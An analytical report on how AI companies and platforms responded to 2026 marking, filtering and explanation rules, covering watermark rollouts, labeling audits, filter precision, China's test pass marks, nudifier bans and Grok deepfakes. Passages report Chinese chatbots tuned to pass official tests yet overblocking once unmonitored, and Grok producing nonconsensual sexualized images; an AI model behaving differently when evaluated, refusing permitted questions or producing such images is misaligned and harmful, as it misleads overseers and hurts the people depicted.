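Plain text cannot carry metadata as a backup, but a provider could log everything its model writes and search the log for matches. Puccetti suggests logging as a possible supplement to watermarks. It does not depend on how freely the model chose its words, so it could help with code and short answers. But it would mean storing people's conversations with the model, which Dathathri and colleagues cite as a privacy drawback.

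## How AI companies responded to the duty to mark their output

The marking rules that took effect in the EU and California on 2 August 2026 allow a first check on the rival predictions. Critics expected companies to supply the visible part of a marking system and little else, while supporters expected them to release methods they had been holding back or develop new ones. The check is rough because both laws date from 2024, so some of what companies did before August was probably preparation, and because systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. But researchers and journalists had already measured enough to show roughly what companies did when no law required marking.

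### Image marks before the rules applied

The best baseline is for image generators. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used ones. Ten came from companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Fifteen openly used another company's model, fifteen ran other companies' models under their own brand, and ten were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

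The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, to see whether the system would label an obvious deepfake. A few systems refused, so the researchers asked them for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched each company's documentation and published code for any mention of marks, read the images' metadata and ran the publicly available watermark detectors.

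The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Most of the 19 relied on metadata alone, and only Gemini's images carried both metadata and an invisible watermark, roughly the pair that the EU code now requires. Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) added one automatically, and another five added one that users could avoid by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. The true share with machine-readable marks may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not find a watermark if its maker disclosed neither the mark nor a detector.

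Some companies left out watermarks that they could have added with existing free software. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose open models power many image generators, use an open-source watermarking library. The researchers found that library's watermark in six systems whose providers had not disclosed it, but could not find it in many others built on the two companies' models.

Before the law, companies had reasons both to mark images and not to. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that customers often want images that show no sign of AI. But a company that runs a social network may be liable for harmful fakes, and image models can get worse when developers train them on AI-generated pictures. Many of the companies that marked their images, including Google, Microsoft and X, also ran a platform or a search engine. Companies therefore already had an incentive to mark images, which a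 weak mandate could have reduced.

Companies' efforts to mark their output do not seem to have weakened as the deadline approached. OpenAI had put signed metadata on images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, according to Rijo. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, by Google's head of EU government affairs (Massin, 2026), lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as further partners in spreading SynthID. If large companies share one image watermark, a single detector could eventually check all their images, which is the aim of the code's February 2027 deadline for interoperability.

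### Labels that platforms promised

A hidden mark helps ordinary people only if the apps they use can read it. In 2024, executives at Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised to help users recognize AI-generated images and videos. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested such promises in October 2025 by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labeling was still a work in progress.

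In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved, but the best still missed a third of the content. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, attributed much of the pattern to each platform being able to read some metadata formats and not others. OpenAI and Google sign their metadata under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, while Meta used the council's older, unsigned format.

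| Platform | Share of AI content labeled, March 2026 | What the platform failed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's format |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Meta's format |
| TikTok | About a third | Meta's format |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | C2PA |

LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which would explain a score of two-thirds. The files carried metadata stating that AI had made them, and the platforms either did not read it or did not show users what it contained, so these failures have little to do with the difficulty of detecting AI content. A C2PA leader at Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata and sometimes use it only internally. Instagram did not read C2PA metadata, although Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee.

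This is policy–practice decoupling, because the platforms had announced a technically feasible measure and carried it out only in part. The improvement between the two audits came before either law applied, so it could reflect preparation for the rules, embarrassment over the first audit, or both. The AI Act's marking duty falls on the companies that supply generators, so a platform's feed could remain largely unlabeled even if all of those companies complied.

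### Who signed the transparency code

According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed the EU's voluntary code by 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Only 103 had signed the part about marking and detection, while 219 had signed the part on visible labels, which is for deployers. The signatories to the marking part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

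Whether a company signed reveals little about what it does. Signatories to the marking part range from Lufthansa to the provincial council of Barcelona, and a few large companies matter far more than the total number. Meanwhile, Adobe and Midjourney were already marking images in 2025, and Apple and ElevenLabs are working with Google on SynthID. A company that stays out still has the legal duty. Staying out is not theater, because the company has declined the most visible symbol of compliance.

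Google signed but objected. Massin wrote that adding regulatory complexity while technical solutions were still evolving could harm Europe's competitiveness, and that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse people. Lisinska and Castro had made a similar argument two years earlier. But Google was already watermarking text when it signed, so its objection to the rule cannot have been that it had no method to use.

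### Text watermarks from Google and Anthropic

Google made its SynthID text watermark generally available in October 2024, according to KEYT, an American television station. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that by August 2026 Google was using SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, as well as its images, audio and video. Google also released a free version that other developers can add to models they run themselves, according to InfoQ (2026). It did all this well before the EU duty applied, although after the EU had adopted the AI Act. This shows that a large company could mark text without an imminent deadline, and makes it harder for competitors to argue that they had no practical method.

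Anthropic followed in August 2026. By early December, it listed 19 models that watermark text, including several it had released before the rule took effect. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six older models, however, the watermark may not work reliably if someone changes the settings called temperature, top_p and top_k, which control how freely the model chooses among possible words. The amount of text affected depends on how many developers change these settings, and someone who wanted unmarked text could choose one of these models and change them on purpose.

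Anthropic's watermark goes further than the law in some respects. It applies worldwide and can mark human writing that Claude only proofread, although the AI Act exempts that kind of editing, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a human-written press release could end up with an AI signature if press officers used Claude to tidy it. Anthropic replied to such worries that light proofreading leaves few words for the watermark to attach to, often too few to detect.

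This is real deployment. A company that wanted only to look compliant would have little reason to mark text in countries where the law does not apply. Anthropic's explanation is less high-minded, though. It marks text everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to restrict the watermark by region, and it is still considering other approaches. If it finds one, it could narrow the rollout. Some users plainly dislike the mark. A free tool for stripping it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*

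### The watermark that OpenAI held back

The rule's effect on text depends heavily on OpenAI. In a MIDiA Research survey from the second quarter of 2026, about half of consumers used ChatGPT, about 40% used Gemini, and about 10% used Claude.

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it released one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at the company, proposed the basic approach in 2022, and Anthropic traces its own method to his proposal. In 2024, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a system had been ready for nearly a year. Almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text. OpenAI also cited technical problems. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*, the company worried about harming people who used its models for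 benign purposes.

When the EU rule took effect in August 2026, OpenAI was still mainly marking images and audio. On 5 October, about three years after it reportedly had a working version, the company announced a text watermark called textGrain. The watermark would reach eligible users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, on all EU plans "over the coming weeks". Developers anywhere could switch it on for some OpenAI models, but it would be off by default. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not specify which output was eligible or give a completion date. On 6 November TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guides to AI, still described the watermark as rolling out.

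OpenAI could have marked text earlier but chose not to. Its technical worries were genuine, but it still had them when it released textGrain, so the technology's immaturity does not explain the delay. However, textGrain may be much better than the 2023 version, which would help explain why the company waited until 2026.

OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU, although it had the same method available everywhere at the same time. Better technology therefore cannot explain the difference in treatment, and the obvious difference between users in Paris and users in Chicago was the law. This comparison is stronger evidence of the law's influence than a comparison of behavior before and after August, because whatever else changed in 2026 changed for both groups. OpenAI says a regional launch gives it room to learn from real use, but that does not explain why it chose the EU.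 Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that the company has not said whether textGrain will become the default worldwide.

Supporters of early mandates were right that a law could lead a company to introduce a method it had withheld. There is less evidence for their stronger claim that mandates make companies invent better methods. Anthropic adopted an existing watermark. OpenAI developed a new one, but it preserves variety in the model's answers, which matters more to ChatGPT's users than to anyone trying to detect the watermark.

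OpenAI's response is minimal deployment. It leaves American users' text unmarked, though that text can reach European readers as easily as text from European users. Leaving the watermark off by default for developers could matter even more, because a firm that builds its own product on OpenAI's model usually becomes a provider with its own marking duty and has to remember to turn the watermark on. In the 2025 study of image generators, marks that model companies used in their own products were often missing from products that other firms built on the same models.

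Critics predicted that companies would rarely publish how often their marks survive editing. OpenAI did better than they expected by reporting an unflattering 17% detection rate for edited text. But OpenAI chose the test itself, and a poor result on a test designed by someone else would be a better sign of candor. Anthropic's public explanations describe the limits of its watermark but give no detection rates.

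### Meta, Mistral, xAI and open models

There is less public evidence about the other large developers. Meta and Mistral signed the marking part of the code, which commits them to watermark longer texts, but it is unclear what either had done about text by 2 December. A signatory that still leaves its text unmarked after the deadline will be a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. xAI did not sign. It added metadata to its images in 2025, but TIMEWELL listed xAI's chatbot, Grok, with ChatGPT as slower than rivals to mark text.

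| Company | Signed the code | Text watermark in early December 2026 | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | On most of its AI-generated text | Real deployment, ahead of the rule |
| Anthropic | Yes | On 19 models, worldwide | Real deployment, with gaps on older models |
| OpenAI | Yes | Rolling out by default in the EU, optional for developers | Minimal deployment, after a long delay |
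| Meta and Mistral | Yes | Unclear | A commitment, with little public evidence on text |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Outside the code |

The marking duty is harder to apply to models that anyone can download. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the AI Act imposes the duty on AI systems, such as an app or a website, and not on the underlying model. A developer who publishes only a model has no duty to mark its output, but a company that builds a chatbot on that model does, even if the chatbot is free and open source. Some open-model developers, including Black Forest Labs and Mistral, signed the code anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese open-model developers, did not.

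If everyone who hosts an open model complied, there would be a different problem. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same DeepSeek model, each with its own secret key. A reader who wanted to know whether that model had written a post would have to consult a hundred detectors, which is impractical even if every watermark works. Google gives away technology for watermarking an open model's output, but there is no shared system for checking the result.

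### Text marks that few people can check

Most readers cannot check a text, even with only three or four large providers. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service, which was still in private preview in early December. Expert groups named in the EU code can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI decides case by case on applications from researchers and expert organizations, but its detector for images and audio is open to everyone. On the day of the December deadline, Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

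Ball (2026), who writes about technical documentation, argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully with Article 50(2) while the person looking at the content learns nothing from the mark. She calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and compares it to automated checks on software documentation, which can confirm that every link on a page works without showing whether a reader could follow the instructions.

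The companies have a reasonable defense for restricting access to their text detectors. The EU code allows this because the results are unreliable, and OpenAI gave the same reason for keeping its tool private. An eligible newspaper or fact-checker can also share what it learns with a much larger audience.

For ordinary readers, though, text marking currently comes close to theater under the definition used here. The mark satisfies the law, but readers are no better able to tell AI-generated text from other writing unless somebody with access checks it for them. This is means–ends decoupling, which can happen without bad faith. Unlike OpenAI's long refusal to release a watermark, it also reflects a real technical gap.

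Watermarks have not obviously reduced the demand for something better. In August 2026, Axios reported, the newsletter platform Substack built in a detector from Pangram, whose software looks for stylistic signs of AI and needs no key. LinkedIn was testing a button for users to report posts that seemed like low-quality AI content, and Snap had stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. These measures have their own errors, and a few examples cannot show what platforms would have done without the law. But these examples do not fit the prediction that an apparent solution would stop people from looking for a real one.

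### Missing and unreliable public detectors

California's law requires public detectors for images, video and audio, so companies have less excuse for keeping these detectors private or not building them. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for such tools from 13 companies whose estimated traffic exceeded the law's threshold. The companies were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the maker of Grok, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Anthropic was not among them because Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video.

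The investigators found no dedicated public detector from seven of the 13 companies. Among the detectors from the other six, only one correctly identified every image from its own company's AI tool. The findings came from 243 tests.

The EU's transition period for existing systems still had months to run, but California's duty had already begun, and Indicator concluded that the seven companies without a detector seemed to be in breach. A company might argue that its traffic was lower than outsiders estimated, or that the C2PA's shared checker was enough. If those arguments fail, the missing detectors are open violations and not theater, because there was no visible activity to mistake for compliance. They also don't match the critics' prediction very well, since critics expected companies to supply visible, checkable measures first, such as a public detector page.

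The five imperfect detectors are better candidates for compliance theater. Each gave its company something to show a regulator but missed some of that company's own generated images. However, the test was so strict that a detector would have failed whether it missed one image in fifty or half of them, and only the latter would do little to serve the law's purpose.

Technical immaturity is a weak excuse for either group. Signed metadata and image watermarks had been in commercial use for years, several companies already offered public tools, and a provider checking its own images controls both the mark and the detector. The shortcomings look more like the result of late or careless work than of unsolved scientific problems. Penalties and repeated outside testing could plausibly fix them, although these measures would not make a text watermark survive paraphrasing.

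## Content filtering and the accuracy it would need

Content filters check material automatically and block, remove or report whatever they classify as forbidden. Platforms run them on uploads, some messaging services on private messages, and AI companies on users' requests and models' output. Filters are older and better tested than text watermarks. Some classify more than 99% of items correctly, but even that can be far too inaccurate when forbidden material is rare.

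### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a messaging service carries one billion messages, and one in 100,000 is illegal. Its filter catches 99% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It therefore catches 9,900 of the 10,000 illegal messages, but it also flags about a million lawful ones, so only about 1% of the messages it flags are illegal.

The filter still classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would do better, at 99.999%, so overall accuracy is a useless measure when the illegal material is rare. The people who receive the flags need to know the filter's precision, which is the share of flags that are right:

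precision = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of items that are illegal, *s* is the share of illegal items that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of lawful items that it wrongly flags. Because precision depends on *p*, a filter can have very high precision in a test but very low precision in use. If the developer tested this filter on 1,000 illegal and 1,000 lawful messages, it would flag 990 of the illegal ones and one lawful one, and the developer could honestly report a precision of 99.9%.

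| One billion items | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 illegal, 0.1% of lawful items flagged | 9,900 | About 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 illegal, 0.001% of lawful items flagged | 9,900 | About 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 illegal, 0.1% of lawful items flagged | 9,900,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 illegal, half of them copies of known files, one false match per billion | 4,950 | About 1 | Over 99.9% |

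The last row describes matching against known files. Software computes a fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of files that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has put that tool's rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. But matching can find only files that are already on the list of confirmed files, so the service in the example misses half of the illegal files.

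Illegal items are more common in selected groups, such as posts that users have reported or the accounts of suspects. The same mediocre filter becomes useful when it checks only these groups, but it can no longer find offenders whom nobody suspects.

Companies can also have staff check flagged messages, but this is hard to do at scale. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day. At the error rates in the first row, a filter would flag about 100 million of them daily. If each took a minute to check, the company would need about 210,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and nearly all the messages they read would be lawful.

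### Scanning private messages in the EU

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse material. The scanning would have covered known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Negotiators have since narrowed the plan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a report that national governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their negotiating position in November 2025. By late November 2026 negotiators had also provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

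Companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages under an interim law that the EU adopted in July 2026 and that expires on 3 April 2028. Governments and the European Parliament disagree about the permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* describes a German diplomatic cable from November in which at least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known material, only among specific users, and only with advance approval. Talks in September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The next round is planned for 8 December.

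The Parliament's position would limit filters to the conditions in which they are most precise. Searching for known files produces almost no false matches, and searching only suspects' messages means that a larger share of what is searched is illegal. The governments' broader position depends much more on the accuracy of classifiers for new images and grooming.

Supporters of scanning can point to accuracy figures in the Commission's 2022 impact assessment. It reported that a classifier for new images, made by the American nonprofit Thorn, could be set to a precision of 99.9%, and that a Microsoft grooming detector was correct for 88% of the conversations it flagged. Both figures came from the developers, and they would hold for ordinary private messages only if illegal material were as common there as in the developers' data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization,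 makes the more modest claim that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy.

Critics cite police figures on what the reports contain. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020 from the American clearinghouse that handles most such reports, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Police confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Germany's federal police said that about 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law.

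These figures are not pure error rates, because some reports begin with a user's complaint and some images are illegal in the United States but not in Germany. They are also much better than the 1% in the worked example, probably because much of today's scanning matches known files and some companies review flags before reporting them. The worked example therefore describes current scanning poorly, but it is a fair warning about extending scanning to new images and grooming, where neither the developers' figures nor the police figures measure how often a classifier would flag ordinary conversations.

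Spain's representative argued for broad scanning by pointing out that Spanish organizations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This shows that such material exists, but not that a filter can find it without also flagging a lot of other content. A German civil-liberties group says that even the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning does not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate. Britain requires a tool to be accredited for accuracy before the regulator can order its use.

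### Copyright filters and the 2022 ruling

Rarity is a smaller problem in copyright because people often upload other people's music and films. Software can reliably match even short extracts, but a match does not show whether the upload is illegal. The same film clip may be lawful in a critic's review and unlawful in a pirated compilation, and the software would match it in both.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to obtain a license and to keep out works that rightholders have identified. These efforts must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. Although the article does not mention filters, they are the only practical way for a platform to check millions of uploads a day in advance.

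Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the blocking duty as a threat to free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that the duty restricted expression and that large platforms would need automatic filters to meet it, but upheld the duty because of its safeguards. Platforms must make best efforts to block infringing uploads, but they must succeed in leaving lawful ones available. The court held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It added that the law cannot require platforms to block content if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to establish that it is unlawful.

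Under the ruling, a platform should not use a filter to block an upload that might be parody, because filters cannot reliably recognize parody. The directive also requires a complaint procedure with human review, but the court treated this as an addition to accurate filtering, not a substitute for it.

Germany's implementing law uses criteria that are meant to be measurable by software. A platform may not automatically block an upload that contains less than half of someone else's work and combines it with other material, provided that the upload uses no more than 15 seconds of video or audio or the uploader has labeled the use as lawful. The upload stays online until the platform has decided any complaint. Compliance is easy to check, but the cutoff is crude because it lets a 14-second infringement go up and allows a 16-second parody to be blocked if its maker did not know to label it.

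YouTube publishes the most useful figures on how such filtering works in practice. Its matching system, Content ID, made more than 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, over 99% of them automatically. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes. At least 2.2 million claims therefore failed, though these were only about 0.3% of the total. By 2024 Content ID was making about 2.2 billion claims a year.

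The true number of bad claims could be higher, because many uploaders do not know that they can dispute a claim, or they fear a copyright penalty if they lose. It could also be lower, because a claimant who does not respond within 30 days loses automatically, so uploaders may have won some disputes by default. A bad claim usually deprives the uploader of income but not viewers, because in more than 90% of cases the rightholder chose to leave the video up and collect the advertising money.

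YouTube's Content ID figures help explain why the company had little reason to wait for a filter that could recognize parody. Automatic claims satisfied rightholders and brought in revenue, while mistakes mostly harmed uploaders. The figures cannot measure the directive's effect, because they cover the whole world and YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, long before Article 17.

### China's numerical pass marks

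European law doesn't define "best efforts" or "adequately" in numbers, but China's security standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, sets pass marks. It took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires companies to maintain and regularly update banks of test questions.

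| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The pass mark for questions that the model should answer penalizes overblocking. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the refusal test but fail this one. The questions cover subjects that a cautious company would be most tempted to block, such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups.

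The accuracy a filter needs depends on how its errors affect people. A 5% error rate would be far too high for scanning private messages. In the worked example it would produce 50 million false flags, and a false flag may lead to a police report. The same rate is more tolerable for a chatbot, where a wrongful refusal annoys the user.

Some evidence suggests that companies prepare for the test and behave differently afterwards. The Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024) describes a company in Hangzhou that failed its first review without a clear reason, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months of adjustment. A developer in Shanghai told the newspaper that models had to answer during testing but that nobody monitored them once they were live, so some companies blocked every question about President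 Xi. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialist agencies had sprung up to prepare companies' models for the test.

These accounts come from a few insiders, but they fit what outsiders find when they question the finished products. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. The regulator wants models to refuse some political questions, so not all of these refusals are overblocking by the government's own standard. But the 5% limit evidently does not stop Chinese chatbots from refusing many political questions, perhaps because it applies only to the questions in the bank.

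China's approach has achieved its narrower purpose, since companies built filters that stop much of what the government wants stopped. The rules set numerical targets for companies to work toward, while Article 50(2) of the AI Act sets no such targets for the makers of watermarks. The government could not get the same result for overblocking by setting a number, because a company risks far more by letting through one embarrassing answer about Xi than by refusing a hundred harmless questions.

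### The EU ban on sexual-image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the marking rules.

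The European Union's amending regulation covers a provider if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting how people may use the system, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. If a system is meant to create intimate images of consenting people, its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

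There is no numerical threshold for an adequate safeguard. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, a stricter standard than the recitals' "sufficiently reduce". The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know how regulators will interpret those words.

Filtering sexual images should still be easier for providers of image generators than for messaging services. Requests to undress a real person are more common than one in 100,000 on the services that attract them, and the provider can refuse a request without reporting anyone. Because a wrongful refusal only deprives the user of a picture, the provider can accept a fairly high false-positive rate in order to miss very few of these requests.

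The services that most plainly fall under the ban have made little effort to comply. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" websites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. The researchers gave each site an AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her fully without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box for users to tick to confirm that they had consent, which does not show that the person in the picture consented.

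The woman in the test did not exist, so the images themselves were not illegal, and the researchers could not directly test how the sites would treat a real person. That was the ethical way to run the audit, and it would be surprising if a site recognized real people but let fictional ones through. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Three days is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their services.

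### Grok and its rivals

General-purpose chatbots are a better test of whether pressure improves filters, because their makers have a lawful business to protect. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. "Sexualized" covers more than the images the EU now bans, but Grok was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute, so its filter had plainly failed.

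A public backlash led X to restrict the tool, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation, according to Euronews (2026). After X announced the restrictions, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The samples are too small, and the requests too varied, for the lower rate to be good evidence of improvement. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem persisted.

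Reuters also sent the same or similar requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This comparison matters more than Grok's own trend because it means that adequate filters for ordinary requests existed before the EU banned anything, so immature technology does not explain xAI's failure. Under a rule that judges safeguards by the state of the art, a regulator could cite these three competitors.

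Even the better filters mainly catch what their makers thought to forbid. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI refused some requests to remove a woman's dress in pictures but removed religious head coverings. A woman who wears a hijab may find such a picture deeply humiliating. The EU ban would not cover these pictures because it applies only to intimate body parts and sexual activity, so companies have no new legal reason to block them.

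### When firms improve a filter

Firms have responded to weak filters according to how much each kind of mistake hurts them. A nudifier site would lose its business if its filter worked, so it has reason to offer just a checkbox until somebody shuts it down. Chinese chatbot companies fear a forbidden answer far more than an unnecessary refusal, so they overblock. YouTube made mistaken matches less damaging by redirecting the advertising money instead of deleting the video.

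Improvement is harder to document. The clearest signs are the refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which Reuters recorded when no EU ban on such images was in force. Fear of scandal, app-store rules and existing criminal law may have been enough to prompt them. Supporters of early mandates can fairly reply that these pressures did not work on xAI or the nudifier sites, and that a ban gives regulators a way to reach firms that do not mind a scandal.

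The history of filtering also weakens the critics' prediction that companies will mostly supply measures that look good and do little. Many filters block a great deal, and the harm often comes from blocking too much. Legislators who want fewer missed items without more wrongful blocks have to make both mistakes expensive for companies. Article 17 formally does this, but a rightholder with a legal department is much more likely to complain about a missed film than an amateur is to sue over a blocked parody.

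## Explaining automated decisions and what current methods deliver

Explanations of automated decisions are harder to check than the accuracy of a filter, whose mistakes a regulator can count once people agree on which items it should have blocked. This is because one refusal can have several accurate explanations, and a false explanation can sound just as convincing. A lender can use software to show a rejected borrower which data a model used and whether a higher income would have changed the result, but the software is much less reliable at ranking the reasons for a complex model's decision.

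### What the laws require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it showed her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had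 told CK nothing new. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the EU court what the company had to tell her.

The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and in plain language, however complex its model is. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this duty. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert in the Vienna case had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores, so that she could check the explanation herself. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal, so a person in her position may have to rely on a regulator or judge to find out whether an explanation is true.

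The GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions is stricter than the AI Act's marking rule. Under the marking rule, a provider can argue that a more robust watermark is not technically feasible, but the GDPR offers no such defense to a company that cannot explain its scoring model.

The AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right can cover decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR right, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide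 the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because of these limits.

Article 13 is one of the postponed high-risk duties and applies from December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from August 2028 to regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Legislators did not postpone Article 86, which formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. The European Union's amending regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption would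 let a bank install a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

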